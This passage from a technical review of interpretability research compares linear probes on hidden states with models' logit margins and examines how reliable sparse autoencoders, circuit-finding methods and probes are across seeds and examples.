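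A linear probe on the hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The arguments had 30 different logical structures, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure they had left out of its training. The model's own logit margin, the score for YES minus the score for NO, had an AUROC of 0.887 without a trained probe. The model therefore usually gave valid conclusions higher margins than invalid ones, but it always said YES because every margin was positive.

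Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 3.5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 2 and 2.5. Both valid conclusions rank above both invalid ones, but a cutoff at zero accepts all four. Moving the cutoff to 3 makes every answer correct. In the experiment, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues chose a new cutoff using 29 of the structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for all 30. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%. Using the median margin as the cutoff worked equally well and didn't require labels, only knowing that half the conclusions were valid.

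These results give a rough estimate of how much accuracy the model loses because of its cutoff. If the margins for valid and invalid conclusions are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.887 corresponds to a maximum accuracy of about 80%, close to what the new cutoff achieved. By the same calculation, the probe's AUROC of 0.964 corresponds to a maximum of about 90%, close to its measured accuracy of 89.8%. The cutoff therefore accounts for 31 of the roughly 40 percentage points between the model's accuracy and the probe's, and only the other 9 require access to the hidden states.

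Putting four worked examples in the prompt had about the same effect as moving the cutoff. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.4%, but the AUROC of the margin rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples therefore seem to have helped mainly by making the model say NO more often, rather than by making it better at logic. They did change the order of individual conclusions somewhat, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between the old and new margins. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any cutoff on the original margin could achieve, so reasoning probably adds useful computation.

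The offset also depends on the prompt. Across five models and 90 combinations of phrasing, answer words and option order, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the quality of the ranking varied much less. A cutoff fitted to one phrasing was less accurate on others, at 63% to 83%. One possible reason that rewording a question can change an answer is that it shifts the margin for all inputs without changing their ranking.

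Villuri and colleagues found an offset of 2.6 standard deviations in the base version of the model too, so preference training did not create it. In the larger Qwen3-8B, the logit margin had an AUROC of 0.980 and the probe 0.989, so the probe added very little. The model's written answers were only 84.8% accurate, mainly because 113 of the 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Applying a fitted cutoff to the margin gave 94.2% accuracy.

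### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

If a model's answers contain no useful information, the AUROCs of the logit margin and of a probe can help locate the problem. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes.

| Regime | Logit margin | Probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | ranks well | ranks well | move the cutoff |
| Concealed | near chance | ranks well | read or change the hidden states |
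| Absent | near chance | near chance | neither |

Finding a case of the third regime required a task in which false statements give no clue that they are false. The prompt describes an ant that starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up. The prompt then gives a final position, and the model has to say whether it is correct. Every wrong position is the correct end of another ant's path, so true and false statements look alike. A probe that received only the stated position had an AUROC of 0.500.

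Qwen3-0.6B said YES to every maze question. The table compares its hidden states and logits on the two tasks.

| Task | Logit margin, AUROC | Probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Maze, 2–3 moves | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Maze, 4–6 moves | 0.538 | 0.581 |

On the longer paths, neither the margin nor the probe is much better than chance, so the model probably never computed the position, though a nonlinear classifier might find information that a linear probe cannot. The shorter paths are the closest case to concealment, because the margin is only slightly better than chance while the probe does moderately well. Villuri and colleagues treat this as a smaller version of the result on logic, but moving the cutoff would help much less here.

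Some of the probe's success on the logic problems has nothing to do with following the argument. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe could still identify valid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.817, because invalid ones often sounded less plausible. The evidence that the hidden states reflect the argument is stronger for conclusions that kept the same words but swapped the roles of two items, where the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

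A large gap between hidden states and answers can also result from comparing different kinds of measure. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe on a Qwen model separated hazardous from harmless medical cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's output detected 65 of 144 hazards, or 45.1%. The paper subtracts one from the other to get a gap of 53 percentage points. But 45.1% is a detection rate at one cutoff, while an AUROC covers all cutoffs. A model whose output ranked the cases perfectly could show the same gap if its cutoff were badly placed. The best attempt to correct the model by changing its hidden states fixed 19 of the 79 missed hazards and caused 4 new misses. A fair comparison would also include a fitted cutoff on the model's own logits.

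*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its probes recovered more accurate beliefs about an opponent or a hidden part of a game than the model stated in words. This shows that the stated beliefs are unreliable, but the missing information might already be in the logits.

### Can a bad cutoff explain the gap in factual knowledge?

A constant offset cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured. Adding the same number to every answer's score leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, so K stays the same. This holds even if the offset differs between questions, because K compares only answers to the same question.

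Their best external score, P(True), is also closely related to the logit margin. It is computed from the model's scores for two labels, one meaning correct and the other incorrect, and it ranks answers in the same order as the difference between those scores. When the probe beats P(True), it therefore finds information that the margin lacks, which is concealment in Villuri and colleagues' terms.

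The two experiments still give different estimates of how much information is concealed. The probe adds 0.008 to the AUROC of Qwen3-8B on logic, but raises K by 14–57% in models of similar size on factual questions. The tasks may explain part of this difference, since recalling an obscure author is unlike checking an argument in the prompt. Another possible cause is the wording of the P(True) prompt, which asked for the letter A or B instead of YES or NO. When Villuri and colleagues used arbitrary letters as labels, the AUROC of Qwen3-4B's margin fell to 0.03 with one order of the options, which means the ranking was almost perfectly reversed.

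P(True) was the best external score in every setting Gekhman and colleagues tried, so a reversal is unlikely. But the letter labels could still have made it less accurate than YES and NO would have. This matters because their definition requires the internal score to beat every external score, and they could test only a few. Repeating the comparison with different labels in the P(True) prompt would show how much of the gap between internal and external scores depends on them.

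### Clues in the text of an answer

Villuri and colleagues' second objection is that when a model writes its own answer, a probe that reads the hidden states afterwards may only be detecting visible properties of the text. When they asked models to write a conclusion instead of judging one, a classifier using ten features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, matched or beat the probes. For the 4B model, with labels from two strong language models, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading and 0.970 under lenient grading, while the probe reached 0.818 and 0.837. The models often failed by writing fragments, which a classifier can detect without assessing the argument.

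Other experiments have also found that surface features, such as length, can help identify correct answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that incorrect answers tend to be longer, and that length alone often detects them as well as more elaborate methods do. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe chose a correct answer from four samples in 34 of 39 cases. A selector that used only length, format and similar features succeeded in 35, largely by avoiding answers that the scoring program could not read. In the 32 cases where all four answers were readable, the probe chose correctly in 27, compared with 20.7 expected by chance, but the surface features did about as well.

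The way researchers build a test can let a detector score well using only the text of the answers. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets. On HaluEval, a score based only on the similarity between the texts of the wrong and right answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports probe results of at least 0.997, but these are weak evidence about hidden states because they come from the question-answering part of HaluEval.

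Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that on HaluBench, where models write freely, the best probes reached 0.91 while this text score was at chance. The clue that the text score measures therefore can't explain the probes' success, but other clues, such as length, still could. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stay faithful to source documents, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

Length doesn't explain every successful probe. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses a probe on the hidden states of a second model, which reads the finished answer, to detect unsupported claims. Answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.664, while the probe's AUROC was 0.894 and fell only to 0.881 when the answers compared were of similar length. But as with the second-model probes that Srey and colleagues tried, this signal must come from the text.

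### What the controls rule out

Gekhman and colleagues controlled for several of these problems:

- They compared answers to the same question, so a probe could not succeed by recognising easy questions.
- The wrong answers came from the model itself and were mostly plausible names, which makes fragments much less of a clue.
- They removed training questions that overlapped with the test facts.
- They trained the probe mainly on questions the model could answer, so that it would learn to separate right from wrong answers and not known from unknown facts.
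- They checked 1,080 of the judge's decisions by hand and estimated its accuracy at over 99%. Poor labels can create a false signal, as Villuri and colleagues found when they judged correctness by shared keywords.

The correct and incorrect training examples still differ in how they were generated. Each correct example was the model's greedy answer and matched the reference text exactly, while each incorrect example was sampled at a temperature of 2, which makes odd spellings and extra words more likely. The probe may therefore have learned partly to score answers higher when they are written in the standard form of a database entry. The reference answers that the researchers added to the test also had this form. The researchers report no classifier trained on the answer text alone, which would show how much the form of an answer contributes to the probe's results.

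If the probe gives tidy names higher scores, that could raise K by placing correct answers above untidy wrong ones. This is less likely to explain the 9% of questions on which the probe ranked first a correct answer that the model never generated. The published counts for questions about spouses imply an average of more than 200 wrong candidates per question, and many of these were probably tidy names too. A probe that responded only to the form of a name would be unlikely to rank the right one above all of them.

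The hidden states of another language model provide a stronger baseline than a list of text features, because they contain much of what a capable reader could learn from the text. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on other models' hidden states did about as well as probes on the model's own, partly because the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

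Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The model's own hidden states now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but none on mathematics. This supports the idea that hidden states contain some information about a model's own memory for facts, the kind of knowledge Gekhman and colleagues studied. The experiment doesn't directly test their result, because its probes predicted success from the question and did not rank answers.

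### Answering questions that have no answer

A model can also fail by answering when it should decline. According to a 2026 experiment with the SelfAware dataset, Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to decline. SelfAware contains 2,338 answerable questions and 1,031 that have no definite answer, such as predictions and matters of opinion. A probe at layer 15 separated the two groups with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on each group) of 97.4%, but the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

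The model also declined about 27% of the answerable questions, so its behaviour had a balanced accuracy of about 49%, no better than chance. This is a fairer comparison with the probe's 97.4% than the 24.4% alone, and it shows that the model was poor at choosing which questions to decline, not simply too reluctant to decline.

A badly placed cutoff would produce a different pattern. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the logit margin between answering and refusing in ten models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on three other sets of questions. They subtracted the score of the highest-scoring token for beginning a refusal from the score of the highest-scoring other token. A positive margin means the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions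 with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.91, averaging 0.81.

If the margin were equally informative on SelfAware and followed normal distributions with the same spread for both kinds of question, a cutoff that made Llama decline 27% of the answerable questions would make it decline about 74% of the unanswerable ones. Llama declined 24% of them. No cutoff would produce refusal rates of about a quarter for both kinds if the margin ranked the questions well. Either the margin ranks SelfAware questions poorly, or the first token doesn't determine whether Llama's full reply counts as declining.

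Another result from the experiment supports the same conclusion. The unanswerable questions that Llama answered lay slightly further towards the unanswerable side of its hidden states than those it declined. If the same information also controlled the margin, Llama should have declined the clearest cases most often.

The results therefore fit concealment better than miscalibration, but this conclusion could be weakened for two reasons. Llama may decline when it doesn't know the answer, rather than when the question has none. Declining an answerable question would then often be sensible, and the model's behaviour would depend on a different property from the one the probe measures. The labels are also uncertain, because a small language model judged whether each reply counted as declining, and a person checked only 15 of the replies. A reply such as "philosophers disagree about this" is hard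 to classify.

The probe's success may also be largely due to how the questions are written. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on a sample of 300 SelfAware questions and on CREPE, a set of real questions from an internet forum. Some CREPE questions rest on a false assumption, and these come from the same source as the rest. The table shows how well different signals identify questions that the model should not simply answer.

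| Signal | SelfAware, AUROC | CREPE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the question, without a language model | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Confidence in the generated answer | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.99 | 0.73 |

On SelfAware, a simple classifier can identify most unanswerable questions from their words. On CREPE, the words help less and the hidden states have a larger advantage over them, though the probe is much less accurate. Hidden states therefore seem to contain some real information about whether a question has a sound answer, but less than the near-perfect result on SelfAware suggests. A probe that Wagner trained on SelfAware reached 0.67 on CREPE, so part of this information carries over between quite different kinds of question.

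Wagner's confidence score cannot replace the missing logit margin, because it measures how probable the model's answer was once it had begun to answer, whereas the margin compares answering with declining. Asking Llama directly whether it could answer gave an AUROC of 0.81 on SelfAware, which means that much of the information can reach the output when the prompt includes that question. This suggests that the prompt affects whether the information appears in the output, and that Llama at least sometimes has a path from its hidden states to its answer.

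In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the errors look more like a mixture of miscalibration and concealment. The margin favoured answering for 27% of unanswerable questions on average, although it ranked questions well above chance. The researchers traced the margin to a small set of attention heads and MLP blocks. Those that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour declining act later and often fail to reverse the preference. But multiplying the activity of the components that favour declining by 1,000 barely changed the number of wrongly answered questions, so weak late signals cannot be the whole explanation.

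A small classifier on the activity of these components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the model's own margin. Some of this gain could come from a better cutoff, because the comparison used the margin's usual cutoff of zero. Nguyen and colleagues would need to compare the classifier against the margin with a fitted cutoff to show how much information the margin loses.

For Llama on SelfAware, the most useful next step is to measure the same margin on the same questions, just before the model's first word. An AUROC close to the probe's would mean the information reaches the logits, and the later text or the labels explain the poor refusals. An AUROC near 0.5 would support concealment, provided the probe also beats a text-only classifier trained on the same questions. Researchers could then change the hidden state along the probe's direction to test whether the model can use this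 information to decide when to decline.

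## How far probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits can be trusted here

A tool's reading can change while the network stays the same, as it did when Dies and colleagues relabelled some statements and retrained their truth probe. The results of SAEs and of methods for finding circuits, the small sets of components behind a behaviour, also depend on random choices or on the researcher's examples. So when a network seems to represent a rare word inconsistently, the cause may be the network or the tool.

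### Matching features from two training runs

The order of an SAE's features is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one training run need not correspond to feature 12 in another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations with different seeds and paired their features one-to-one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity.

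The one-to-one pairing of features with the highest total cosine similarity can differ from matching each feature to its nearest neighbour. Suppose feature A1 in the first SAE has a cosine of 0.91 with B1 in the second and 0.82 with B2, while A2 has a cosine of 0.87 with B1 and 0 with B2. B1 is the nearest neighbour of both A1 and A2. The best one-to-one pairing matches A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.69. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 would total only 0.91.

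Each SAE feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared between two SAEs only if both vectors matched those of the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 30% of features in a large SAE trained on Llama 3 8B met this test.

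Agreement is much higher for small dictionaries. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) trained an SAE with only 15 features on a reasoning model's hidden states, averaged over each sentence. Across five seeds, an average of 93.3% of features matched, though one pair of runs matched only 80%. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) studied models that turn a whole text into one vector. For one of these models, agreement fell from 91.8% to 87.0% and then 54.5% as the dictionary grew from 512 to 32,768 features. The table's last column multiplies each share by the dictionary size.

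| Experiment | Dictionary size | Shared features | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues, reasoning model | 15 | 93.3% | 14 |
| Peng and colleagues, text embeddings | 512 | 91.8% | 470 |
| Peng and colleagues, text embeddings | 32,768 | 54.5% | 17,900 |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% | 13,800 |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% | 39,000 |

As dictionaries grow, the proportion of shared features falls but their number rises. This fits Peng and colleagues' theory that an SAE learns the most common features first and a larger one adds rarer features. They also found that about 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE they trained.

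The experiments used different networks and matching rules, so dictionary size doesn't explain all the differences between them. Peng and colleagues' largest SAE here also allowed twice as many features to be active at once as their smallest. Paulo and Belrose varied dictionary size and the number of active features separately on Pythia, and increasing either one reduced agreement.

### Are the unshared features the rare ones?

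On average, the more often a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature is active, the more likely it is to appear in other SAEs trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia and found that the least active features in one were typically missing from the other eight, while the most active ones appeared in all of them. Yet many unshared features were active more often than features that all nine SAEs shared.

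*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features had a close match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% had one in at most 5%. The features that almost never recurred were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that nearly always did. They also responded more often to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Someone studying rare words is therefore likely to rely on the kind of feature that another seed would not reproduce.

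The unstable features also mattered less to the network. The researchers removed either some stable features or four times as many unstable ones, replaced GPT-2's hidden state with the resulting reconstruction, and measured how well GPT-2 predicted the next token. Removing the stable features hurt its predictions much more. Based on the average frequencies above, the unstable group was active about 1.6 times as often in total, so the rarity of unstable features alone can't explain the difference.

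An unstable feature may still describe something real. Suppose one SAE learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no cosine between them exceeds 0.67, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable features in GPT-2 rarely recurred across runs, but the space spanned by the unstable features in one run closely matched the space spanned by those in others. They don't claim that this explains every unstable feature.

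Conversely, two features can match without having the same effect on the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing a feature's match in a second SAE can substitute for removing the feature itself. In three experiments on image models, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 matched pairs passed. No randomly assigned pair passed, so matching is informative. But in the first experiment, 208 of 512 especially strong matches still failed.

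### What an autoencoder leaves out

The reconstruction error is the remainder h − ĥ, where ĥ is an SAE's approximation of the hidden state h. Researchers often report its size as a fraction of variance,

(average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average hidden state. The fraction was about 11% for the main GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues. Anything in the remainder is invisible to someone who looks only at features, so the absence of a feature for some property doesn't show that the network fails to represent it.

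*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the part of the hidden state that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct into features the dictionary doesn't yet contain, other error that is linearly predictable from the hidden state, and nonlinear error. Larger dictionaries reduced the total error, but the trend suggested that some would remain at any dictionary size. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that publications use "dark matter" for several quantities, so their percentages are not always comparable.

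SAE reconstruction error is larger for rare tokens, at least in GPT-2. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) gave the model single tokens without context and found that the squared error fell as token frequency rose in all three layers they plotted. The effect was weaker for pairs of tokens. They attribute the trend to the SAE's training data, in which some short sequences occur over a million times more often than others, so the SAE learns to reconstruct the common ones especially well. However, the plotted error is not relative to the length of the hidden state, so if rare tokens have longer hidden states, their error could be larger even when the SAE captures the same share of them.

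**Out-of-distribution text.** The evidence here is less direct. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2 on simple stories without typos, using one character per token so that a typo could not change how the text was split. They trained SAEs on its hidden states for the same stories. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more features were active than on clean text. They report that the reconstruction error often rises too. Their main score adds this error to a measure of how unusual the active features are, so the score doesn't show how much each contributes.

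The extra features that the SAE uses for text with typos have been interpreted as spurious concepts in the network. But like the network, the SAE was not trained on typos, so it may need more features to approximate unfamiliar hidden states. Training another SAE on text with typos, without changing the network, would help distinguish these explanations. If the extra features disappeared, they were due to the lack of typos in the first SAE's training data.

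In a similar comparison on medical text, *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applied general-purpose SAEs and SAEs trained on clinical text to the same model, Gemma 2 9B. The general-purpose SAEs left more linearly predictable error, which an SAE could in principle have learned to represent. Since the network and the text were the same, this part of the error came from the SAEs.

The error doesn't always matter much, however. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) replaced the hidden states of two language models with SAE reconstructions and found that the models' predictions stayed largely intact, even on text from outside the SAEs' training mix. But that text came from Wikipedia, so it was not very unusual. An average can also hide failures on rare tokens. If an SAE misses 10% of the variance on 99% of tokens and 60% on the rest, it misses only 10.5% on average.

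### Circuits that depend on the examples

To find a circuit, researchers choose examples of a behaviour, such as prompts that require a certain kind of answer, and search for the components that matter on those examples. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuits that a common method found in the same network. The circuits may have changed because the method overfitted to the prompts, or because the network processes the paraphrases differently. But the rating circuits that Feldhus and colleagues studied changed little under most rewordings.

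Anani and colleagues designed a method that keeps only the stable components of a circuit:

1. It deletes each example with probability p and runs an existing circuit-finding method on those that remain.
2. It repeats this many times and counts how often each component, such as a neuron or connection, is in the circuit.
3. It certifies a component as in the circuit if the share of runs that include it exceeds a threshold τ, and as out if the share that exclude it does.
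4. It makes no decision about the other components.

The guarantee covers up to r changes to the set of examples, where each change adds, removes or replaces one example and

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

The formula holds because, if someone changes r examples, a random deletion removes all of them with probability at least pʳ, and the change then makes no difference. The share of runs that include a component can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If the share started above τ, it stays above one half as long as pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r can be at most 5, and each run uses only about a tenth of the examples.

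This argument shows that most runs will still agree with the original decision. It doesn't show that the share of runs that agree stays above τ, so a rerun on the changed examples might yield no decision about a component that was certified before. The published theorem, that the decision itself cannot change, is stronger than the formula supports.

The guarantee is still useful with this correction, but it covers only certified components and holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence, because the method estimates the shares from a finite number of runs. It also assumes that the network and the circuit-finding method stay the same. Paraphrasing every prompt in a set of a hundred counts as a hundred changes, so a guarantee with an r of 5 does not cover the kind of instability that Méloux and colleagues found.

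A stable circuit can still be a wrong explanation, for instance if every example contains the same misleading clue, so Anani and colleagues also tested their circuits on new data. In an image classifier, the certified circuit for "African crocodile" kept a neuron that responds to teeth and left out one that responds to birds. The certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and had up to 80% fewer components.

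### Probes and uncertain answers

Probes seem to work worst on the inputs that models answer least consistently. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Response Uncertainty and Probe Modeling*, studied facts such as the year a historical figure died or the location of a place. They typically asked each model the same question 20 times and measured uncertainty as the variance of its answers. They sorted the questions by uncertainty, divided them into overlapping groups, and trained a separate linear probe on each group to predict the correct year or location from the model's hidden states.

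Probes were less accurate for groups with more uncertain answers. Across six models and six datasets, the rank correlation between uncertainty and the probe's R² ranged from −0.67 to −0.99. Two model-dataset combinations are missing because the models' answers hardly varied. Each group had its own probe, so the result isn't due to probes trained on easy questions failing on hard ones.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the information behind uncertain answers is spread over more coordinates of the hidden state, which makes it harder for a probe to learn. If so, part of the problem is the probe, and more training examples might fix it. But the network may also contain less information about obscure people and places, in which case no probe could recover what is missing. Training probes on increasingly large sets of examples would help distinguish these explanations, because accuracy should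 keep rising if the probe needs more examples and level off early if the network lacks the information.

The choice of measure could also contribute, because R² depends on how widely the correct answers vary. A probe with a typical error of 50 years has an R² of 0.96 if the years in its group have a standard deviation of 250, but 0.75 if the standard deviation is 100. The groups also overlap, so their results are not fully independent evidence.

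A probe's poor accuracy on uncertain questions is weak evidence that the network lacks the information. Successful probes also need checking, because they may rely on surface clues in an answer's text.

### Separating the tool from the network

Two experiments can show whether an inconsistency comes from the network or the tool:

1. Keep the network fixed and vary the tool. For an SAE, change the seed. For a circuit, change the examples. For a probe, change the training questions or the labels.
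2. Keep the tool's settings fixed and vary the network, by applying the same procedure to copies trained with different seeds.

Both experiments should measure something comparable across networks, such as a probe's AUROC, because the coordinates of separately trained networks don't correspond. The second experiment still includes variation from the tool, since each network needs its own probe or SAE. If the two sources of variation are independent, their variances add, so the network's share is

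network variance = variance in experiment 2 − variance in experiment 1.

Suppose a researcher measures how well probes detect errors about common and rare names, and gets these standard deviations in AUROC:

| Names | One network, several probes | Several networks, one probe each | Due to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| Rare | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0.018 |

Almost all of the extra variation for rare names comes from the probes. The networks contribute about the same variation for both kinds of name, although from the second experiment alone they would appear to differ much more in how they represent rare ones. A real test would need many runs, because a standard deviation estimated from five runs is typically off by about a third.

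An untrained network is a useful extra comparison. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that few features recurred across seeds, far fewer than in the trained model. Automatic descriptions of the untrained network's features could still score highly, so a convincing description does not by itself show that a feature reflects something the network has learned.
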